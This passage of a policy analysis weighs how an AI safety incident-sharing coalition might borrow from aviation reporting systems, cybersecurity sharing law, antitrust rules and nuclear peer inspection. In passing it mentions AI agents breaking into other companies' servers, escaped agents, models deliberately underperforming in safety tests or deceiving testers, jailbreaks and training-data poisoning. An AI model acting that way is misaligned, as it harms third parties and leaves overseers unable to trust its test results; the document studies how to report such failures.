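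These are small repairs, and it is hard to show how many accidents they prevented. Reynard concedes this in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, even though he directed the system and believed it had saved lives. An advisory committee drawn from the aviation industry and government reviewed 353 reports in 1982 and judged 97.7% of them relevant to safety. That is good evidence that people weren't filing trivial reports to get the waiver, though the committee was assessing a programme it helped to guide.

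The system is cheap for its size. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, puts the contract for processing reports at about $3 million a year, as much as the Frontier Model Forum's operating revenue in 2025. NASA expected up to 126,000 aviation reports a year, which would bring the total to roughly 2.4 million by the end of 2026. About 85% of the expected reports would come through airlines, which forward what their employees have already reported internally, so most reporters today have told their employer first.

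### The limits of the safe harbour

Three documents protect a co-pilot who reports an incident to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. An agreement between NASA and the FAA, last replaced in June 1999, governs how NASA runs the system and keeps the identities of people who report from the FAA. A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, forbids the FAA to use a report, or anything derived from it, in enforcement unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA's advisory circular, AC 00-46F, contains the waiver of penalties.

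The regulation stops the FAA from building a case on the co-pilot's own words. But the FAA may learn of her mistake from a controller or a radar record, and then she needs the waiver. The FAA can still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she lacked the qualifications or competence to fly.
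- The FAA had not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

A pilot who breaks a rule deliberately can keep only one of the two protections. If he knowingly descends below the permitted altitude to get home in fog, and no accident or crime is involved, the FAA still can't use his report against him. But he loses the waiver, so the FAA can use other evidence to suspend him.

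A deadline based on a "should have known" test would improve SAFE's draft. In aviation, a body outside the FAA can also settle disputes about the test, because pilots can appeal suspensions to the NTSB.

Reynard thinks that a reporting system might succeed without the waiver but not without the ban on using reports. The ban also has the stronger legal form. It is a regulation, which the FAA can normally change only after public notice and comment. The waiver is in a circular, which does not have the force of law and which the FAA can replace more easily. A coalition could copy this by putting the ban on using reports in its charter and the details of leniency in an ordinary policy.

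Both protections restrain only the FAA. They don't stop the co-pilot's employer from dismissing her, or a passenger from suing her. Her main protection against those risks is that nobody outside NASA should learn her name from the report.

### Pooling flight data through ASIAS

The ASRS depends on people noticing a problem and choosing to report it. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which began in 2007, also uses data from flight recorders, such as speed, altitude and engine settings. Airlines contribute this data along with safety reports from their employees. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, combines these with radar tracks, weather and other information.

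By the early 2020s, more than 40 airlines, which account for about 99% of US airline flights, had joined the programme, along with many corporate aircraft operators. An executive board with members from government and industry, including airlines and unions, governs the programme, with one co-chair from the FAA and one from industry. Agreements between MITRE and the participants set out what MITRE may do with their data.

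| Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|
| Look for hazards across the whole industry | Use the data to punish an airline or its staff |
| Check whether known risks are growing and whether safety measures work | Publish findings that identify an airline or crew |
| Show an airline how its own record compares with the industry average | Show an airline another airline's data |

An airline might learn, for instance, that its aircraft approach a certain runway too fast twice as often as average, but it would not learn which competitor does best.

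Federal law supports these limits. Since 2012, a statute has protected ASIAS studies and the airline data behind them from public-records requests to the FAA. An FAA rule prevents the agency from using data from an approved flight-data programme against the airline or its employees, except in cases of criminal or deliberate acts. These protections give MITRE, as a trusted intermediary, legal backing that a private AI coalition could not create by contract.

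However, confidentiality can limit oversight. In 2013, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA inspectors had only limited access to ASIAS. An inspector who oversees one airline might be unable to see a trend that MITRE can see across airlines.

Having the data doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then examined FAA data and voluntary safety reports, and counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft near the airport were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. In 85 of these cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. A coalition that copies aviation's methods of collecting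 data should also decide who has to respond to a warning, and by when.

### When the reporter is a company

The FAA can offer to waive penalties for pilots who report incidents because it controls those penalties. American AI developers don't need a licence to operate, so no agency can offer to waive a licence suspension. They have more reason to fear lawsuits. Congress could limit that risk, as it has for companies that share information about cyber threats. Until it does, an AI incident exchange will lack the kind of incentive that brought in about half of the early reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

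Companies also have more to lose from the events SAFE would cover. Reynard explains that most aviation incidents create no legal liability, which makes people more willing to describe them. When an AI agent breaks into another company's server, there is a victim, and someone may have committed a crime. The nearest equivalents in aviation are the accidents and crimes that NASA passes on with names attached. The ASRS is therefore good evidence for accepting confidential reports of AI near misses, but it gives little support for treating break-ins the same way. The NTSB investigates aviation accidents and publishes its findings, and federal law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages.

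Destroying the original reports would protect a company less than it protects a pilot. Even if SAFE deleted its copy of a report, a court could order the company to produce the logs that members must preserve under the draft. Public-records law also protects individuals more than companies. NASA relies partly on an exemption for personal privacy to keep reporters' identities secret, but the Supreme Court held in *FCC v. AT&T* (2011) that companies have no "personal privacy" under a related exemption. If a government agency ran an AI exchange, companies would probably have to rely on the exemption for confidential business information.

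The most difficult problem is hiding who reported. Finlayson and Ims considered it for nuclear power in 1983, when the United States had 75 operating plants. Aviation had thousands of commercial flights a day and perhaps five times as many private ones. Nuclear reporters would be easier to identify because the same operators ran the same plants every day. The nuclear regulator also usually penalised the company rather than the employee. For both reasons, Finlayson and Ims suggested hiding the plant's identity as well as the person's, and giving plants some immunity too.

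Finlayson and Newton tested the idea with sample reports in the follow-up study. They found it would be difficult to publish summaries of individual reports without revealing who had filed them, unless editors cut the summaries heavily. They recommended publishing individual alerts only rarely and relying mainly on trend analyses.

A report's source is harder to identify when more people could have filed it. If each detail in the report rules out half of the remaining candidates, it takes about log₂ *N* details to get from *N* candidates to one.

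| Possible sources | Details needed to identify one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 pilots | About 13 |
| 75 nuclear plants | About 6 |
| 6 AI companies | Fewer than 3 |

Real details narrow the list of possible companies unevenly, some much faster than others. A report that mentions a rented cloud server, a cybersecurity test and a model due for release next month might point to one AI company. If an editor removes all three details, the other developers may not learn what went wrong. Identifying one of the 120 organisations in Nvidia's alliance would take more details, about seven, but only for problems that most of them could have had, and few of them train frontier models.

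Pooled statistics would help less in a six-member AI safety coalition than they do in ASIAS. If only two companies report a certain kind of failure, each can subtract its own cases from the total and learn the other's. An intermediary could withhold any figure based on fewer than, say, four companies, but with so few members that would hide many of the most interesting results.

Alternatively, an AI coalition could let employees report directly. NASA runs a similar system for railways, in which participating railroads agree with their regulator to protect employees who file reports from fines and from punishment at work. An AI coalition could put that promise in its participation agreement. An engineer could then describe a failed test environment to an intermediary before layers of managers had softened the account. The promise would deal with employees' fear of dismissal, but not with the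 company's fear of lawsuits. Colleagues on a small team might also still guess who had written the report.

The FAA also encourages companies to be open without offering them anonymity. Its *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) invites manufacturers and other approved organisations to disclose their own apparent violations. Under its disclosure schemes, the agency generally forgoes a fine if the company comes forward before the FAA finds out, the violation was inadvertent and the company fixes the cause. This leniency probably matters more to a company than having its name removed if readers would identify it anyway.

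## Cybersecurity sharing groups and their legal protection

Companies have been warning one another about cyberattacks for more than 25 years, mostly through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). President Clinton called for them in a 1998 directive on critical infrastructure, and American financial firms opened one of the first, FS-ISAC, a year later. ISACs resemble SAFE more closely than NASA's system does, because their reports come from companies. A federal law has protected companies that share such information since 2015, but as of early December 2026 it was due to expire within days.

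### How FS-ISAC works

FS-ISAC is a non-profit funded by its members' fees and governed by a board they elect. To join, a bank, insurer or broker signs a membership agreement, and FS-ISAC checks that the firm is eligible. FS-ISAC gives access only to staff whom the firm has authorised.

Suppose a bank receives emails carrying malicious software. Its analyst sends FS-ISAC the sender's address, a digital fingerprint of the software and the address of the server that the software contacts. The bank can submit these under its own name or anonymously. FS-ISAC's analysts review the submission, add what they know about the attacker and send it out with a traffic-light label. Other banks can block the server the same day without needing to know which bank was attacked first.

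FS-ISAC wrote its own definitions of the labels to settle who may receive an amber report. Under an older version, members could share amber information with other members, and green information also with partners such as government agencies and other ISACs. A firm that breaks the rules can lose its access or membership, which is a serious penalty because its competitors would still receive the warnings.

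FS-ISAC has thousands of members. If each member had the 0.5% chance of leaking assumed earlier, a report sent to 1,000 firms would leak more than 99% of the time. Banks share anyway because most leaks would do them very little harm. The address of a criminal's server has almost no value once banks have blocked it, and a bank that reports anonymously isn't embarrassed if its report leaks.

Some AI reports, such as a list of accounts that an attacker has used, would be just as low-risk for a company to share. But a report on an escaped agent is useful mainly because it explains what the company did wrong, and that explanation would hurt the company if it leaked.

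FS-ISAC doesn't require members to submit anything, though firms that only read still pay fees. The Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of cybersecurity companies, requires every member to contribute a minimum amount of intelligence, which it scores for value. It tells members who supplied each item but hides the victims' identities. An AI coalition would need a similar contribution rule to prevent free-riding, and the Alliance's experience shows that competitors will accept one. The rule is easier to run in cybersecurity, though, because security companies see new attacks every day. An AI developer might go three months without a serious incident, and a quota would then reward it for submitting trivial reports.

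### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives conditional legal protection for sharing "cyber threat indicators", which describe an attack or a weakness, and "defensive measures", which detect or block one. People often call the Act "CISA 2015", but it is separate from CISA, the cybersecurity agency.

| Protection | What companies get | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
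| Liability | Nobody can sue them for sharing or receiving covered information, or for monitoring their own systems | They must act for a cybersecurity purpose and first remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. To share with the federal government, they must generally use the Department of Homeland Security's channel |
| Competition law | Competitors may exchange covered information and help one another | The purpose must be to prevent, investigate or reduce a cyber threat. Price-fixing, boycotts and exchanges of customer lists or competitive plans remain illegal |
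| Public records | Federal, state and local governments don't have to release the information on request | The company must have shared it with the government under the Act |
| Regulation | Agencies can't use the information to regulate or punish a company's lawful activities | Agencies may use it when they write rules on cybersecurity |

Sharing remains voluntary, and a company that receives a warning has no duty to act on it, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes. Companies keep legal privilege and trade-secret protection for what they share, according to *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), by the law firm Perkins Coie.

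The Act's protection against lawsuits covers sharing information about an incident, but not the incident itself. If a bank carelessly loses its customers' data and then sends FS-ISAC the attacker's details, the customers can still sue over the loss, but not over the report. A developer whose agent broke into a hospital's network would be in the same position. In SAFE's case, the Act would therefore do little to ease the fear of victims' lawsuits.

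The duty to remove personal information would also be harder for AI companies to meet. Biometric Update's *Will Congress reaffirm US cyber threat sharing framework before it's too late* cites a legal analysis that calls this duty one of the Act's most challenging, even for ordinary cyber data. A server address contains little personal information, but an AI agent's log can contain thousands of lines of customers' messages.

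### Two lapses and a December deadline

According to Lawfare, the Act has an expiry date because its powers caused significant concern when Congress passed it. Its first ten years ended on 30 September 2025, as a government shutdown approached. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) gives the dates of the two lapses below, citing the cybersecurity agency's guidance.

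| Period | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under the law that reopened the government |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under a spending law |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a stopgap spending law |

The February law applied retroactively to the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). It therefore protected companies that had shared information during the gaps, but they could not have counted on that protection when they shared it.

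In early December 2026 the Act was still in force, but Congress had not yet agreed on what would follow. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reports that another stopgap spending bill appeared inevitable and that the White House had suggested running it to 31 March. All three extensions of the Act so far have come in spending laws, so a fourth seemed likely, though it would again last only weeks or months.

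The annual defence bill was the other possible way to extend the Act. The House version would extend it through 2035, and 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. But the Senate voted in July not to begin debate on its own version, and Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports fears that the bill could fail for the first time in decades.

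Few people in Congress oppose the Act itself. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for it, has blocked a long renewal because he wants to add a ban on officials pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. If a coalition relies on a statute for legal protection, that protection may depend on an unrelated dispute.

The lapses also provide rough evidence of what happens when the protection disappears. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, said he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He supports renewal, so his admission is more convincing than the warnings of groups lobbying for it. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more.

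This is roughly what one would expect, since established groups have contracts, working systems and years of practice, and their lawyers could assume that Congress would restore a popular law. An AI coalition has none of these, so legal uncertainty would probably hurt it more than it hurt the Cyber Threat Alliance.

### The audit of automated sharing

The Act required the Department of Homeland Security to build a system for receiving indicators from companies. The department created Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service run by the cybersecurity agency, in which participants' computers exchange indicators without waiting for a person to read them.

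In September 2024 the department's inspector general reported that use of the service had fallen to its lowest level since 2017. Participants shared about 93% fewer indicators in 2022 than in 2020, and the number of participants also fell. The Act was in force throughout, so legal protection was not enough to sustain use of the service.

The inspector general traced much of the decline to one federal agency, which had stopped sharing because of security concerns about moving its data into the service. The cybersecurity agency also had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supplied data. Customers were never going to sue a government agency, so the loss of its data provides little evidence about whether liability protection works. It better illustrates the risk of relying on one big contributor. If one member of an AI exchange supplied most of the useful reports and came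 to doubt the exchange's security, the exchange could lose most of those reports within a month.

The figures also cover only one channel. Companies may have kept sharing through ISACs or commercial services, where analysts explain the raw data. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Act had helped sharing between the government and others. The law seems to have removed an obstacle to sharing, but companies still needed a useful service.

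### Dangerous capabilities and misbehaving agents

Congress wrote the Act to protect computer systems from attack. It defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. Some AI safety reports fit this definition, but many don't. The table gives a plausible reading of how the definition applies to six kinds of report.

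| What a developer might share | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents planted in public code to corrupt AI models | Probably | They are an attack on the integrity of a system |
| The software flaw an agent used to enter another company's server | Yes | It is a security vulnerability |
| An analysis of why the agent ignored its instructions | Doubtful | It may go beyond what is needed to describe the threat |
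| A jailbreak that produces instructions for a chemical weapon | Doubtful | It defeats a safeguard, but may threaten no computer system |
| A test showing that a model could help design a pathogen | No | The danger is to people, not to a computer system |
| Evidence that a model deliberately underperforms in safety tests | Probably not | Nobody is attacking a system |

The Act would therefore probably have protected OpenAI if it had shared the flaws its models exploited at Hugging Face. It would have been less likely to protect an explanation of the test environment failure that led to the break-in, which other developers need more.

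The Act may also not cover distillation, because it excludes actions that only violate a consumer service's terms of use, and a distiller may do little else. Daniel thinks the current definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but wants Congress to add distillation attacks explicitly.

The House's renewal would add a definition of AI and address AI that companies use for cybersecurity. MeriTalk's account of it does not mention dangerous capabilities or models that deceive their testers, so even a ten-year renewal might leave reports on either outside the Act. According to Bureaucracy Times, the GAO told Congress in November 2026 that experts saw uncertainty about liability as a key reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools.

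### Why competition law worries AI developers

The 2015 Act's exemption from competition law also does not apply to information that falls outside the Act. The main US prohibition, section 1 of the Sherman Act, bans agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without asking whether they did any good. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

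Safety is not necessarily a defence under either test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the rule of reason doesn't allow a defence that competition itself is harmful. An AI coalition would therefore do better to argue that exchanging reports helps its members make better products than to argue that competition between them is dangerous.

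Felstead goes through the kinds of cooperation that might cause trouble. The table combines that analysis with some examples.

| Exchange or agreement | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and joint safety tests | Low | Likely to survive the rule of reason |
| Access to a rival's unreleased model | Moderate | The rival could infer product plans |
| Release dates, prices or customer data | High | Companies could use them to avoid competing |
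| A contract to pause development after a failed test | Very high | A court could treat it as an agreement to restrict output |

The antitrust risk of a pause depends largely on how companies arrange it. A company that decides on its own to stop training a dangerous model runs little risk because it has made no agreement. If several developers promise one another to stop whenever any of their models fails a test, they have agreed to limit output. Using a common outside auditor with fixed tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, but one company's failure would still stop another company's work. A pause required by law would be legal.

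Most exchanges of the kind SAFE proposes are near the top of the table. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold them, but losing a case would be expensive. Private plaintiffs as well as the government can bring antitrust cases, and a successful plaintiff normally recovers three times its losses, so an agreement that cost customers $100 million could cost its members $300 million.

### Anthropic's request and OpenAI's answer

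In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to coordinate on safety. The three companies had already been talking for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

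Lehane's and Amodei's positions conflict less than they seem to. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that the talks Lehane described appeared to concern cooperation on safety, not an agreement to slow down. Lehane is probably right that companies can exchange jailbreaks without a waiver, and Amodei had good reason to ask for one before discussing how fast rivals should develop their products. A coalition that wants to do both should keep them separate, because a legal challenge to the discussions about speed could expose the records of the jailbreak exchanges.

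By 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver. Whatever its outcome, the case may discourage other executives from publicly asking for permission to coordinate.

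Antitrust officials have been sceptical of an exemption. Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for one and compared them to digging a moat against competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any developer with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes all three.

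These assurances lower the risk of a government case over shared jailbreaks, but only a statute could bind the next administration or stop private plaintiffs like those who brought the September lawsuit.

### The proposed exemptions

Felstead's paper, published in November 2025, proposes several remedies. The most direct is an exemption modelled on the 2015 Act. The Law Reform Institute has drafted one that would let companies exchange information or assistance about a "frontier model risk" in order to prevent, investigate or reduce it. It would cover the pathogen test that the 2015 Act leaves out. A separate clause would let the government ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The exemption's scope would depend heavily on how "frontier model risk" is defined, because a vague definition could let companies present almost any discussion of a rival's product as safety work.

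Congress could also widen the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. That law already requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of a venture pay only actual damages if they lose. In the example above, damages would fall from $300 million to $100 million. The law excludes agreements that restrict output, but Felstead would add a narrow exception for pauses that are temporary, transparent and open to review.

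The agencies could act without Congress. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They asked the public for advice on a replacement in early 2026 but had not issued one by the summer, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. New guidelines could describe safe ways to share information about AI incidents, as a 2014 policy statement did for cyber threats.

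A coalition can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan. In 2014 the company CyberPoint asked about a platform for sharing cyber threats, and the department replied that it had no present intention of opposing it. The answer isn't binding, but asking would be an easy first step for SAFE, which could submit its draft rules and find out which clauses worried the government before asking 120 organisations to sign them.

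Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrower exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. It would cover most of the reports that the 2015 Act leaves out, but not an agreement to slow down. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. The bill had not passed by early December, so companies could not yet rely on the exemption.

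Opponents doubt that the companies want the exemption for safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, treat the call for it as a ruse. This objection is stronger against a general waiver than against the Banks–Schiff list. A company gains little market power by telling a rival how its own agent escaped, but it could gain a lot by agreeing with that rival to release nothing before June.

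### Plans for an AI sharing centre

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC) to share information about threats to AI security among critical industries. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the centre had opened.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) that would connect frontier developers with national security agencies. Their main concern is hidden tampering with models. They cite Anthropic research that found 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes. An ISAC is well suited to this kind of threat because a developer that finds poisoned files in a public code library can send the others a list of files to delete from their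 training data without revealing anything about its own model.

The government has moved faster on ordinary software flaws. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that AI systems discover. The Treasury, the cybersecurity agency and the Department of War manage it. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the clearinghouse checks reports, removes duplicates and helps companies prioritize repairs. Gold Eagle covers flaws that AI finds in other software, so a developer whose model had deceived its testers would have no obvious reason to report there.

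Gold Eagle also depends on the 2015 Act. Industry associations told House leaders that the programme would be "fundamentally at risk" without it, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). An AI-ISAC that relied on the Act would face the same risk, and the Act would not protect developers who reported many of the failures that most worry safety researchers.

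Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced in July 2026, would instead create a voluntary reporting system specifically for AI safety incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Such a system could accept a report of a failed test environment, which fits badly under the 2015 Act. To attract candid reports, it would need its own protections, including a limit on how victims' lawyers could use the information a company volunteered.

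## Peer inspection in the nuclear power industry

American nuclear operators report their mistakes to one another, and since the early 1980s they have also sent staff to inspect one another's plants. They do this through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that they fund and govern. INPO grades each plant, and its president shares the grades with the operators' chief executives but never with the public. The system has probably made plants safer. In its best-known case, though, the operator of a badly run plant failed to act on INPO's warnings for more than two years, until the regulator closed the plant.

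### Why operators policed one another

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated wanted stricter regulation, but it also told the industry to set and police its own standards. The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) two months later, in December.

*Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's history based on more than a hundred interviews, describes nuclear utilities that mostly kept to themselves before the Three Mile Island accident. Rees argues that they united afterward partly because they saw unsafe utilities as a threat to all the others. Another accident anywhere might have turned the public and Congress against nuclear power altogether, and careful operators would then have lost their plants too. Federal law also required every operator to contribute, at that time up to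 $5 million for each of its reactors, if an accident caused more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covered.

An invented example shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose there are 66 plants, and a serious accident at any one would close them all. The chance of an accident is 1 in 20,000 a year at 65 of them and 1 in 200 at the last. Every plant then faces a risk of closure of about 0.8% a year, and the bad plant accounts for 60% of it. A careful operator that removed every risk at its own plant would reduce its risk of closure by only 0.005 percentage points, while bringing the bad plant up to the normal standard would reduce it by 0.495 points, about 100 times as much. The careful operator would therefore have a strong reason to lend the bad plant some good engineers, as operators sometimes do.

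Shared danger doesn't always lead to inspections, however. The chemical industry founded its Responsible Care programme after the Bhopal disaster of 1984 without any.

Every company that runs an American nuclear plant has belonged to INPO from the start, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). The members elect the board, which in 2007 consisted of 14 utility executives. A council made up mainly of people from outside the industry gives advice but has no vote. INPO is therefore fairly independent of any one utility, but not of the industry as a whole. Unlike a company that signed the White House Accord, a nuclear utility can't choose its own inspectors or hide its grade from the other chief executives.

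### How an inspection works

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million per reactor and 33 times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in 2025. INPO paid its staff as much as they could have earned at a utility, so it could hire people who knew the plants as well as the operators did.

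An inspection team has about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are utility employees on loan to INPO for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are utility employees who join for one inspection. The Deepwater Horizon commission reports that this last group can't come from the utility under inspection, although INPO says teams also include some of that utility's staff.

An inspection takes five or six weeks. The team studies the plant's data for two weeks, spends two weeks on site, and writes its report in another week. It may then spend a week going through the findings with INPO's president. On site, inspectors watch people at work, including operators handling emergencies on a simulator. They also look at maintenance, engineering, radiation protection and training, and at how managers respond when someone raises a problem. They don't use a checklist, and they hold plants to higher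 standards than the law requires.

At a final meeting the team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive, including impressions too subjective for the written report. The plant replies with a list of repairs, and INPO's next team checks whether they worked. (INPO tested a different schedule in 2019, with a smaller team returning to the plant to confirm the findings.)

INPO grades plants from 1, for excellent, to 5, for a substantially reduced safety margin. It began grading after a meeting of chief executives in 1983. By 2011 about 40% of sites had a 1, between 40% and 50% had a 2, and the rest had a 3 or a 4. INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

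Once a year, INPO's president meets privately with the chief executives and tells them every site's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO names only the plants with a 1, which one former executive compared to winning an Academy Award. Jim von Suskil of NRG Energy told Claims Journal (2010) that the chief executives' peers "really challenged" them about their results and plans to improve. Telling chief executives matters because a plant manager may have to wait a year for money to replace a pump, while the chief executive can approve it the next morning.

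Grades also affect insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities own together, covers damage to a plant and some of the cost of replacing its electricity. NEIL reads the grades at INPO's office and charges well-graded plants less. It requires a utility that leaves INPO to arrange equivalent oversight, but none has ever left. If a member ignores INPO's findings, INPO can take them to the member's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. Suspension would make insurance hard to get. By 2007, INPO had never suspended a member.

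Plants have improved. INPO reports that in the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91%, and most had no such shutdowns. But not all of this improvement is due to INPO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators earn more money when their plants keep running. Every American operator belonged to INPO, so there are no American non-members to compare them with.

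The inspections also missed problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had been growing for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's hardest test was Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a letter to Philadelphia Electric's directors. The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

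| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds that the plant is declining and tells the company's top two executives |
| December 1985 | INPO inspects the plant earlier than planned and gives it a 5 |
| June 1986 | The NRC sends the company a report criticising its management |
| October 1986 | INPO again inspects early and raises the grade to 4 |
| November 1986 | The NRC's chairman meets the chief executive privately |
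| 31 March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut down |
| September 1987 | INPO gives the plant a 5 again |

Pate wrote to the chief executive in January 1986 that standards at Peach Bottom were "unacceptably low", and met him and Austin privately in April. Pate found the company's management defensive. The Deepwater Horizon commission describes a rating of 5 as one that triggers a shutdown, but INPO had no power to close Peach Bottom, which ran for another 15 months after the inspection that gave it a 5.

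On 24 March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and a week later it ordered the plant to close. The Deepwater Horizon commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the order. In his letter, Pate credits six General Electric engineers, whom the company had hired in late 1986 to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The engineers complained to managers, saw no improvement and went to the NRC. Pate's version is more believable because he wrote it within a year of the events and gave others the credit when he had good reason to claim it for INPO.

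INPO's visiting teams had apparently not seen the worst misconduct. In the company's internal investigation, witnesses described operators playing video games, having rubber-band fights and, once, all sleeping at the same time. Yet INPO had raised the plant's grade only five months before the shutdown. Operators can behave well while 20 visitors watch them for two weeks, but it is much harder to do so for months in front of someone who works the same shifts. Inspectors visiting an AI developer would have the same problem unless they could also read logs from the months between visits.

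INPO had more influence after the shutdown. At the chief executive's request, it formed a five-person industry panel to advise on the plant's recovery. The company then sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel, and blamed the plant's operators for problems that the panel traced to head office. In December 1987 the company refused to show INPO its investigation, but relented when Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. INPO's reviewer found a seven-inch stack of documents with no summary or conclusions.

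In his letter, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that the company had removed operators and plant managers from their jobs but had apparently held nobody at head office accountable. He asked the company to send the letter to the NRC, NEIL and the plant's co-owners, which took the criticism well beyond INPO's usual audience. The letter soon became public. Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, about three weeks after Pate wrote the letter, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019).

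The NRC later proposed fining the company $1.25 million, its largest fine up to then, and fining 33 operators, as the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reports. One of the plant's two reactors stayed shut until May 1989 and the other until December.

Regulatory action short of a shutdown had no more success than peer inspection. The NRC fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 and warned its chief executive, but only closing the plant worked. After that the company needed others' permission to reopen, and INPO's poor opinion of its management became a serious problem. NEIL, the shared insurer, had been entitled to see Peach Bottom's inspection reports since November 1984, but Pate's history mentions no action by NEIL before the shutdown.

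### The fight over INPO's reports

INPO withholds its reports from the public but gives the regulator limited access. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) explains that the NRC inspectors stationed at each plant had to read INPO's evaluations but could not keep copies or base regulatory action on them. NRC staff said the inspectors usually already knew about any serious problems.

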